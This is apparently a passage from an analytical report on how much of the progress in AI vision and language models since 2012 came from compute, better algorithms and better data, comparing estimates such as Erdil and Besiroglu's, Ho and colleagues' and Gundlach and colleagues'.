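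The factor of 44 depends partly on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and the factor would have been 30 if training had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the newer networks' learning rate fell during training, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. But when they repeated the analysis with ResNet-50's higher accuracy as the target, they found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as for AlexNet's accuracy.

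A more basic limitation is that the study starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. Nobody knows how much compute the hand-designed methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, or whether any amount would have been enough. Hernandez and Brown therefore think the factor of 44 may strongly underestimate algorithmic progress in image classification.

They also combined their result with an estimate that the training compute used in the largest AI experiments of any kind grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Multiplying this by a 25-fold efficiency gain over the same period gives a 7.5 million-fold increase in effective compute. Algorithms account for only a fifth of that increase on a logarithmic scale. But the largest experiments included game-playing systems that used far more compute than any image classifier, so this share is weak evidence about vision.

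### Dividing progress among algorithms, compute and data

To study vision specifically, Erdil and Besiroglu extended an existing dataset of 124 models tested on ImageNet, using the results and training details in the original papers. They took at most three models from each paper and left out reimplementations and any networks designed by automated search. Because few papers stated the training compute, they estimated it from each network's design, the number of training images and the number of passes through them.

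They then fitted a formula for top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the network's first guess is right:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (Year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (Year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

P is the accuracy, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Compute and data are measured relative to AlexNet, which has a value of 1 for both. The two terms containing the year represent algorithmic progress, one for methods that use compute better and the other for methods that use data better. Because the formula multiplies σ(C) by σ(D), a shortage of either compute or data limits the accuracy.

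The formula predicts a score of 61 per cent for AlexNet, close to its actual score of about 63. Ten times the compute would raise the prediction to 66 per cent, as would two more years of better algorithms. Ten times as many photographs would raise it only to 62 per cent.

On average, the estimates imply that better algorithms halved the compute required every nine months. Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why this is faster than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Hernandez and Brown's target, AlexNet's accuracy, is easy to reach by later standards, which makes algorithmic progress look slower. Erdil and Besiroglu also think retrained networks benefit from better software libraries, which hides some of the progress. The second reason is less convincing, because both studies count FLOPs and faster libraries mainly affect how quickly a chip performs them.

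Erdil and Besiroglu divided the credit using Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over the possible orders of adding the inputs. The table gives the shares for some of their pairs of models. BiT-L is a very large convolutional network, and ViT-e is a vision transformer.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
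| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Over the whole period, algorithms and compute contributed about equally to progress, though algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute and data mattered more later. Data accounts for none of the progress among the early models because they all trained on the same ImageNet photographs.

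Most of the algorithmic gain came from methods that used compute better, which explained between 4 and 11 times as much of the improvement as methods that used data better. The common summary that hardware and algorithms contributed equally is slightly imprecise, because the compute share includes higher spending as well as cheaper hardware.

The halving time is highly uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 25 months, equivalent to an annual efficiency gain of 1.4-fold to 10-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few models to estimate how it changed. Several quite different sets of constants fitted almost equally well, and the researchers had to add assumptions about plausible values to keep the estimates for data realistic.

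The paper also has inconsistencies. It describes some intervals as 95 per cent in one place and 90 per cent in another. Its table lists a 23.7-point fall in error from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and a further 13.8 points from ResNet-50 to ViT-e, but only 27.6 points from AlexNet to ViT-e. The shares may still be right, but they are best read as rough proportions.

No later decomposition has clearly replaced Erdil and Besiroglu's. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools several estimates of efficiency progress, still uses their figure for vision.

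### What larger datasets made possible

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of more data directly in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017). They used JFT, an internal Google collection of 300 million images that software had labelled automatically and often wrongly. They trained the same kind of network on subsets of different sizes and found that performance on several vision tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of images. Each tenfold increase therefore brought roughly the same gain. Larger networks gained more from the extra images, so the benefit of more data depended partly on compute.

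The vision transformer showed this dependence more clearly. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) introduced the model, which cuts a picture into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. A convolutional network has some assumptions about images built in, such as that an object looks much the same wherever it appears, but a transformer has to learn most of these from examples.

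The vision transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks when both were trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, but overtook them after pre-training on the much larger JFT dataset. This fits Sutton's argument that general methods eventually beat built-in knowledge, though here the general method needed far more data as well as compute. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) notes that later researchers needed substantial effort to match the original results without JFT. Better training methods could therefore make up for some of the missing images.

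According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Karpathy tried a miniature vision transformer with the same compute as LeCun's 1989 network, and it performed poorly. The transformer would not have helped LeCun with the compute he had, so it is hard to count it as a fixed efficiency gain.

Some of the credit given to transformers may belong to the resources used to train them. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith and colleagues (2023) pre-trained modern convolutional networks on a version of JFT with about 4 billion images. These networks performed about as well on ImageNet as published vision transformers with similar compute budgets. This suggests that the switch from convolutional networks to transformers explains little of the progress at the frontier of image classification. Other algorithmic changes may still have mattered, because convolutional networks had themselves improved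 greatly since AlexNet.

### Which images to train on

In all these experiments, people or software had labelled the images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, used captions instead. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs of images and text from the web and trained a network to match each image with its own text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The network could then classify photographs into categories that nobody had specified during training.

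A better algorithm turned captions that had been on the web for years into useful training data. Researchers had already tried to learn from these captions. Siméoni and colleagues trace the idea to a 2016 network that predicted the words in a caption, and say the approach reached its full potential only with CLIP's matching method and a similar system called ALIGN.

OpenAI did not release CLIP's dataset, so outsiders could not tell how much of CLIP's success came from the choice of image-text pairs. Gadre and colleagues isolated this effect in *DataComp* (2023), a contest in which the network, training program and compute budget are fixed and participants may change only the data. Contests usually fix the data and have participants improve the network. In DataComp, participants choose pairs from a pool of 12.8 billion or bring their own.

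DataComp's best selection of training data contained 1.4 billion pairs of images and captions. A network trained on it classified 79.2 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on ImageNet's labels. OpenAI's CLIP, with the same design and training compute, scored 3.7 points lower. Since method and compute were equal, the difference must come from the data. But choosing the pairs takes talent, and it also takes compute because the best filters are neural networks.

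*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to models that answer questions about pictures. It keeps the model design and the budget of 25 billion training tokens fixed, and presents data curation alone as a way to improve the models.

### The DINO models

The leading general vision models of 2025 and 2026 can no longer be explained by compute or algorithms alone. One prominent line, Meta's DINO models, learns from images without labels or captions, an approach called self-supervised learning. One copy of the network processes part of an image and is trained to match the output of a second, slowly changing copy, called the teacher, which processes more of the image.

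DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters, six times as many as its predecessor. Siméoni and colleagues, who developed it, write that the most critical components for leading vision models are "abundant high-quality data and substantial compute resources", but their own experiments only partly support this claim.

DINOv3 started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. It used the previous model, DINOv2, to group similar images and then sampled evenly from the groups, which left 1.7 billion. It also searched for images resembling those in established datasets. In shorter training runs with the same number of steps, the final mixture beat the unfiltered pool by only 2.4 points on ImageNet (87.2 per cent against 84.8), but by 17 points on a test of recognising animal and plant species (87.0 against 70.1). ImageNet results alone would therefore understate the benefit of curation.

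More compute could even make the model worse at some tasks until researchers found a fix. As training continued, classification accuracy kept rising, but after about 200,000 steps the model got worse at segmentation (marking which parts of an image belong to which object). By the end of the long training run, the largest model was worse at segmentation than it had been early on. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with a new method called Gram anchoring, which keeps the relations between different parts of an image close to those in an earlier version of the model. Segmentation improved within 10,000 further steps.

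A newer model suggests a larger role for training methods. In *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) adapt the DINO models' training method by hiding the edges of objects from the network more often, so that it has to infer where they are. They report that their 1-billion-parameter model, LingBot-Vision, estimates distances in indoor scenes better than DINOv3 does, and that a 0.3-billion-parameter version matches DINOv3.

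That smaller version has 23 times fewer parameters, but Fu and colleagues distilled it from the larger LingBot model, so the larger model's training compute also counts. The result comes from one benchmark, though *Kosmo-GFM* (2026) provides some further support. It compared mid-sized versions of both models as starting points for reconstructing 3D scenes and got the best results with LingBot-Vision.

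### The Segment Anything models

Meta's Segment Anything models outline objects that a user points to or names. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the improvement over earlier versions largely to a "data engine". An AI model proposes phrases such as "striped cat", another outlines the matching objects, and people or other models check the result. People then correct the cases that fail.

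At first people did all the checking. Their decisions became training data for AI checkers, which roughly doubled the speed of the process. The resulting high-quality dataset contains 4 million different phrases and 52 million outlines, and a second, entirely machine-labelled dataset has 1.4 billion outlines.

Carion and colleagues tested how much each dataset contributed, using a score out of 100 that combines recognising an object with outlining it accurately.

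| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Existing outside datasets | 23.7 |
| Outside and machine-labelled | 32.8 |
| Outside and high-quality | 45.5 |
| All three | 47.4 |

The machine-labelled data added 9.1 points alone but only 1.9 once the model also had the high-quality data, so the model learns largely the same things from both datasets. In a separate test, a change to the network's design added 1.5 points, far less than the 9.1 from the machine-labelled data alone, though scores from separate tests are not directly comparable.

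These tests cover only the last steps of development. Every version tested already built on years of work on network design and included a large pre-trained vision network. The tests also don't separate data from talent, because people had to devise the data engine. SAM 3 has 38 authors, compared with three for AlexNet.

In the full evaluation, SAM 3 scored 54.1, more than double the best earlier system's score and about 74 per cent of the estimated human score. In *SAM 3D*, Malik and colleagues (2025) used a similar mixture of people and models to label three-dimensional shapes, and they credit this method with breaking a "data barrier" in that field.

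### Vision inside larger models

Some of the best vision systems now come from work on other problems. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) describes Vision Banana, an image generator adapted to analyse pictures by drawing its answers, such as by colouring every car red. On Cityscapes, a test of labelling street scenes, it scored 69.9 and SAM 3 scored 65.2. Neither was trained on that dataset. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) reports an even higher score on the same test using publicly available generators.

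Specialised models keep an advantage on some tasks. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) finds that specialised models recover sharper distances, while general image generators do best on drawings and other stylised images. Most of the compute and data behind the generators' vision results went into training them to produce pictures, so a breakdown of progress that covered only vision research would leave out those inputs.

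Multimodal models, which process both text and images, cause a similar problem. They usually contain a vision encoder, a network that converts images into a form the language model can use. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists the encoders in several model families. InternVL3.5 uses a 300-million-parameter encoder in models with up to 14 billion parameters, and a 6-billion-parameter encoder only in the largest. Gemma 3, from Google, uses the same 417-million-parameter encoder in all three of its sizes, so a larger encoder can't be the reason a larger Gemma 3 answers questions about pictures better than a smaller one. The larger model may interpret the question better, or make better use of the same visual information.

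The best encoder also depends on the task. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a DINOv3 encoder attached to a small language model averaged 36.6 across a range of tests. A smaller encoder trained on captions averaged 36.9 with the same language model, even though DINOv3 is much stronger at tasks such as segmentation.

### What image classification can't show

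The two main studies of algorithmic progress in vision both measure how well a network labels photographs. This is a narrow task, and the best systems have little room left to improve at it. Siméoni and colleagues report that accuracy on ImageNet has plateaued in recent years, so the test no longer captures much of the progress in segmentation or 3D reconstruction. The DINOv3 experiments showed that a model can even improve at classification while getting worse at locating objects.

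The results also do not establish how performance will grow with further scale. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) points out that there is still no definitive scaling law for pre-training vision models, unlike for language models. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula describes how past models differed, and they warn against using it far outside the range of those models.

The balance of inputs may also differ where images are hard to obtain. ImageNet's creators could download photographs and pay untrained people to label them, but hospital scans are private and need a specialist to interpret them. According to the same medical study, cost, privacy and regulation have kept curated medical images scarce and held back large models for medicine. The small share of progress that Erdil and Besiroglu attribute to data therefore does not show that data would matter little in such fields.

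## How much of language-model progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms?

Compute has probably contributed somewhat more than software to the progress of language models since 2012, though estimates of software progress vary so widely that software may have contributed more. Most of these estimates also count better data as algorithmic progress. Recent experiments suggest that most of the measured gain from algorithms comes from two changes, chiefly the switch to the transformer. Both changes appear to help more as compute grows, so the gain from them can't be attributed to algorithms or compute alone.

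### The main historical estimate

To estimate software progress, Ho and colleagues needed models from many years that had all been evaluated on the same benchmark. They collected results for over 400 models on three old benchmarks, two made from Wikipedia articles and one called the Penn Treebank, and ran 25 of the models themselves. About 230 results included all the details their formula requires. The benchmarks measure how well a model predicts the next token, so the study doesn't directly measure progress in coding or answering questions.

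In their formula, the size penalty shrinks at a rate a each year and the data penalty at a rate b. Dividing these rates by the scaling exponents α and β shows how much more useful each parameter and each token becomes per year. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two rates add up:

g = a/α + b/β

Halving time = ln 2 / g

The preferred version of the formula gives a halving time of 8.4 months, which means the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year. The 95 per cent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly reduction of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten versions that predicted best, the middle estimate hardly changed, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or 256-fold to 1.6-fold a year.

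They also used Shapley values to divide the improvement from one model to another between compute and better algorithms. In the table, compute includes larger models and more training text. The LSTM is an improved type of recurrent neural network (RNN).

| From | To | Compute | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) | GPT-3 (2021) | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 (2021) | 89% | 11% |
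| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |

These shares favour compute more than the earlier figure of 58 per cent because the table divides up the predicted improvement from one particular model to another. The 58 per cent is compute's share of the average growth in effective compute over nine years. GPT-2, for example, came only a year after the transformer it is paired with, so algorithms had little time to improve, but OpenAI had greatly increased the compute.

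The algorithmic share shrinks in the later pairs, which Ho and colleagues think is more likely due to faster growth in compute spending than to a slowdown in algorithmic progress. They checked whether efficiency improved more slowly after various cutoff years and found no sign of it.

### When some laboratories have better methods

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how assuming that all laboratories had equally good software could distort this result. If the laboratories with the best methods also collect the most data, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to data and underestimates software progress. It overestimates software progress if laboratories with excellent methods instead decide that they can lead the field with modest datasets.

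Whitfill simulated both cases using the study's actual dataset sizes and dates, and set the true growth in data efficiency at 45 per cent a year. The estimate fell to 16.5 per cent when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and rose to 93 per cent when they went with less (a correlation of −0.5). The size of these errors depends on how much laboratories differ, which he had to assume.

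He also gives a reason to suspect that Ho and colleagues overestimate algorithmic progress. Experiments with fixed methods give a value of about 0.37 for β, the exponent for data, whereas Ho and colleagues get about 0.04. They calculate the rate of progress as b/β, so a β nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. If the same correction applied to parameters, the annual gain would drop from 2.7-fold to about 1.12-fold, and algorithms would have contributed very little.

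That correction is probably too large. Whitfill calls it a first-pass estimate, and much of the gap between the two exponents may have a simpler cause. The experiments measure how fast the penalties shrink, but Ho and colleagues left out E, the loss of a perfect predictor, and so measured how fast the total loss shrinks. For a model like Chinchilla, the penalties make up only about 8 per cent of the loss, so an exponent of 0.37 on the penalties would appear as roughly 0.03 on the total loss. Leaving out E lowers both b and β, so their ratio may be about right even though both are small. Ho and colleagues report that including E made little difference to the halving time.

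The wider objection still holds. Laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work, and a table of past models can't fully correct for that.

### Later estimates

One way to isolate the effect of compute is to compare models that the same developer trained with the same methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this with two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. A single slope relating the logarithm of compute to the logarithm of the time horizon explained about 91 per cent of the variation within families and benchmarks.

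From that slope, one can calculate how much of the historical growth in time horizons came from compute. The rest is software progress, which Whitfill and colleagues estimate at about 3.5-fold a year. The slope comes from only two model families, and it flattened somewhat for the largest models.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens and colleagues, gives a similar rate. They find that methods shared across the industry made models 7.5 times as efficient between roughly early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the falling prices of open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. This estimate is for the cost of running models, which need not fall at the same rate as the cost of training them.

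Looking for individual models that match an older one with less compute gives more erratic results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) did this using a scale that combines many benchmarks, and also measured how much capability rose each year at a fixed amount of training compute. That yearly rise ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the scale.

The highest estimate here comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong about how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's score falls. Its author acknowledges that some of the figures depend heavily on single models, such as Grok 3, and therefore prefers the median. The analysis leaves out proprietary models whose training compute is unknown, which the author expects makes the estimate too low.

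In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho collected estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error bars. His own best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

The table's last column converts each rate into compute's share of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale. It assumes that training compute grew fivefold a year, Epoch AI's figure for frontier language models since 2020.

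| Source | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.2-fold | 67% |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 62% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 3.5-fold | 56% |
| Mertens and colleagues | Exam questions, shared methods only | 3.5-fold | 56% |
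| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 41% |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Matching earlier models | 60-fold | 28% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability at fixed compute | 0.1 to 1.6 units | not comparable |

Four of the six comparable estimates put algorithmic progress between twofold and fourfold a year, which would attribute between half and two-thirds of overall progress to compute. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because some of them share data, methods or authors. The two higher estimates measure broader or different quantities. The 60-fold rate is weak evidence of the pace at the frontier, because matching a score that someone else has already reached is usually easier than reaching it first.

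### Which algorithms made the difference?

Even the lower estimated rates of algorithmic progress are hard to reconcile with how little the models seem to have changed. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If training efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's training would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but both are transformers with fairly similar designs.

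To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its components, one at a time, with older versions. The figures here come from an early version of their paper, and a 2026 revision changes several of them but not the pattern.

| Newer component | Older component | What it does | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | GeLU | Determines how a unit responds to its input | 1.17 |
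| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | Tells the network where each token stands | 1.44 |
| Normalising before each layer | Normalising after it | Keeps the numbers in a manageable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW | SGD | Decides how to adjust the weights | 1.87 |
| Cosine decay | Inverse square-root decay | Makes the adjustments smaller over time | under 1.05 |

None of these improvements is nearly large enough to explain a gain in the thousands, and together they achieve even less than their separate figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four older components. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.43 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to a Model T engine, which might perform far worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Removing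 one component from a modern design therefore exaggerates how much that component contributed to progress.

They also noticed that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains from it than later papers that test it alongside others. One study they cite found that poor tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, can raise training costs by 68 per cent, but they left this effect out because the evidence was too uncertain.

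The switch from the LSTM to the modern transformer gave a larger gain, but only 6.3-fold at this small scale (7.9-fold in the revision). Gundlach and colleagues contrast this with a 60-fold gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, but that figure comes from Hernandez and Brown, from a translation test with an older kind of network. Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

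### Why the transformer's advantage grows

The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a modern transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP. At about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 26 times as much. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its efficiency gain changes with the amount of compute.

If the gain follows a power law, these two points are enough to estimate its exponent. Compute rose 30-fold and the gain rose 26/6.3, or 4.1-fold:

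log(4.1) / log(30) ≈ 0.42

The gain therefore grows roughly as compute to the power 0.42. From 3 × 10^16 to 10^23 FLOP, compute increases another 3.3 million-fold:

26 × (3.3 × 10^6)^0.42 ≈ 14,000

The fitted loss curves give a similar exponent. After subtracting the unavoidable part of the loss, Gundlach and colleagues find that the transformer's loss falls as compute to the power −0.093 and the LSTM's to the power −0.067. To match the transformer's loss, an LSTM would need compute that grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute therefore grows as the transformer's compute to the power of about 0.39.

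This changes what "algorithmic progress" means. Suppose a developer in 2020 trained a transformer with ten times as much compute as the year before and no new algorithms. With an exponent of 0.42, an LSTM would have needed 26 times as much compute to improve by the same amount. A conventional decomposition that uses the LSTM as its reference would attribute a factor of 10 to compute and the remaining 2.6 to algorithms. That extra gain depended on the earlier invention of the transformer, but the developer had only added compute.

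The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model, so ten times the compute meant 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. Chinchilla's rule increases both about 3.2-fold. The two rules recommend similar models for small amounts of compute, but for large amounts the older rule trains models on far too little text.

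Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives an efficiency gain from switching rules of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 7.3 at 10^23. However, it uses the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to be wrong. With the corrected constants, the gain at 10^23 FLOP is only about 4, which fits better with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2 to 4 for the largest models of the time.

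For a budget of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 21,400 times over the LSTM. The transformer accounts for a factor of 846, the Chinchilla rule for nearly 10, and everything else for less than 3. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule make up 91 per cent of the total. Correcting the Chinchilla constants would mainly move some of the credit to the transformer, since the experiments compared the LSTM directly with transformers trained on plenty of text.

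If this is right, developers of small models have benefited much less from new algorithms than the usual estimates imply. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also sorts innovations by whether they depend on compute, but it counts a method as compute-dependent only if it gives little or no benefit at small scale. Under this narrower definition, a method that gives a modest benefit at small scale and a far larger one at large scale would not qualify.

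### How far can small experiments be extrapolated?

Nobody has trained an LSTM with 10^23 FLOP, so the large estimates are all projections. The fits use only runs of at least 10^16 FLOP, and according to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17. The LSTM curve is therefore fitted to about one order of magnitude of compute and extrapolated over roughly six more.

Small errors become very large over that distance. If the second measurement had been 20 per cent lower, at 21 instead of 26, the exponent would be 0.35 and the projected gain at 10^23 FLOP would be about 4,000 instead of 14,000. The 2026 revision by Gundlach and colleagues gives a central estimate of 3,360 for the gain at the 2023 compute budget, about half the 6,930 in the early version. In a similar test, it changes the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, which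 produces estimates from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total across that range, so the sources of the gains are more certain than their size.

The exponents could also be wrong if the LSTMs needed better tuning. Tuning made a large difference for SGD, an older rule for adjusting weights. SGD performed very badly when the model processed many examples at once, but came within a factor of two of the newer rule when the model processed fewer. The measured gap could also be too small, because both kinds of model processed passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers are thought to have a greater advantage on longer ones.

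Data from real models give the theory little support so far. In a sample of 103 transformers and 127 other models, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer's gain rose only from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25. But their formula used the same scaling exponents for both kinds of model, which nearly rules out a large change with scale. Versions in which the exponents varied fitted the data almost as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not test the theory either, because its starting models covered too narrow a range of compute.

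The match between the experimental and historical totals doesn't count for much, because they cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues compare their 6,930-fold gain for 2012 to 2023 with the statistical study's 22,000-fold gain for 2014 to 2023, and conclude that only a factor of about 3 is missing. At the rate of 2.83-fold a year that they quote, the gain over the full eleven years would be more than 90,000-fold, leaving a factor of 13 to explain. Better data could account for some of it.

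### What makes one model better than another?

Mertens and colleagues ask a different question: why do some models score higher than others? Their 809 language models came out between October 2022 and March 2025, and all have scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Their regression explains each score by four things:

Score (in log-odds) = compute + release period + developer + remainder

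The release-period term captures methods that spread through the whole industry, and the developer term captures lasting advantages of particular companies, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder includes anything specific to one model, such as extra training for exams. Ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which would lift a score from 50 to 69 per cent.

Across all 809 models, compute explains about a third of the differences in scores and the developer about 14 per cent. Nearly half remains unexplained. Some companies get far more out of their compute than others. DeepSeek's models are 2.3 times as efficient as those of small developers, and Microsoft's are 60 times as efficient. Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

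Compute matters more than algorithms among the highest-scoring models. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77 per cent of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, and 88 per cent of that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of their last. Better algorithms played a larger part in the progress of small models. The compute that a major developer needed to reach a modest score of 15 per cent, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold, and shared and company-specific methods contributed about equally to the fall.

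The 80 to 90 per cent figure for the frontier is the share of a top model's score that the regression attributes to its size, compared with the baseline of a small developer in the first period. It is not compute's share of progress over time, which depends on how much each factor changed. Mertens and colleagues report that compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, and that this alone could account for the whole improvement in the top score. But Epoch AI's growth rate of fivefold a year would give only about 50-fold over the period they cover.

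The choice of models probably explains much of the discrepancy. The comparison starts from Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4, released in March 2023, was stronger. Starting from a weaker model trained with less compute makes the growth in compute look larger than it was at the frontier. GPT-4.5's training compute is also an estimate, because OpenAI has not published the model's size or training data. If compute grows fivefold and shared efficiency grows 3.5-fold, compute accounts for 56 per cent of progress over time, as shown in the table above, which is close to the older estimate of 58 per cent.

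The balance also varies by subject. Mertens and colleagues find that shared methods produced an 11-fold gain on a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. They also find wider differences between models on the mathematics problems, and suggest that some developers concentrated on mathematics.

### GPT-5 and the gains from post-training

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5. It was clearly more capable, but Epoch AI estimates that it probably used less training compute. If so, better software accounted for the whole improvement and also made up for the reduction in compute. That is difficult to explain if frontier progress comes mainly from larger training runs.

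Much of the gain most likely came from post-training. GPT-5 was trained to reason step by step, while GPT-4.5, a very large model, was not. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The comparison is not entirely fair, because reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question.

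Most of the estimates above miss such gains. Ho and colleagues deliberately studied only pre-training, and their data end in 2023. The experiments with LSTMs cover the same years. In an online reply to readers, Gundlach says reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), longer contexts and newer optimisers are important but outside the paper's scope. According to Epoch AI, developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to calculate a reliable trend.

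Some indirect evidence comes from OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU. From this comparison, Epoch AI calculates an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year. Ho writes in the same article that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He considers better data a more likely reason than scale-dependent algorithms, because such algorithms should help most when training compute is growing.

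One pair of models isn't enough to overturn a decade of evidence, and GPT-4.5 may not have used its compute especially well. Mertens and colleagues find that it was less efficient compared with OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was compared with Meta's.

Although GPT-5 had a smaller training run, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's total research compute, including experiments as well as training, grew exponentially at a nearly steady rate from 2018 to 2025. Some of that compute presumably helped researchers find the methods that made GPT-5 cheaper to train.

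Whitfill and colleagues' forecasting model treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of time horizons, even though software contributes much of the direct gain. They make this assumption partly because it is plausible and partly because it simplifies the mathematics. When they add human researchers to the model, the result holds only if growth in the number of researchers slows along with growth in compute.

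## How much of language-model progress came from better data?

For small language models, better training text has saved more compute since 2019 than better model recipes have. The main evidence is a single experiment on models far below the frontier. Its baseline already included the two largest algorithmic gains described in the previous section. Developers of the largest models publish too little about their training text for outsiders to make the same comparison.

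### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress are whatever improvement remains after subtracting the effect of compute. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that much of this remainder comes from better data, and that analysts should treat compute, algorithms and data separately. He relies on his experience in the field and admits that, without detailed evidence, his case is "theoretically just vibes".

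He expects that a model of GPT-4's size, trained on as much data as GPT-4 but of the kind used for GPT-3, would do substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. Nobody has released such a model, so people attribute the improvement from better data to scale. As a real example, he compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2, which has almost the same design but performs far worse. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much of it machine-written and aimed at the skills that benchmarks test.

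The Qwen3 example doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's dataset is also larger, so part of the improvement counts as a gain from compute. Some of the rest may be limited to the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge compares Qwen3's training to obsessive preparation for a single exam. He thinks this is still progress, since the exam covers skills people want, and few will mind if Qwen3 knows less about obscure forum posts from 2008.

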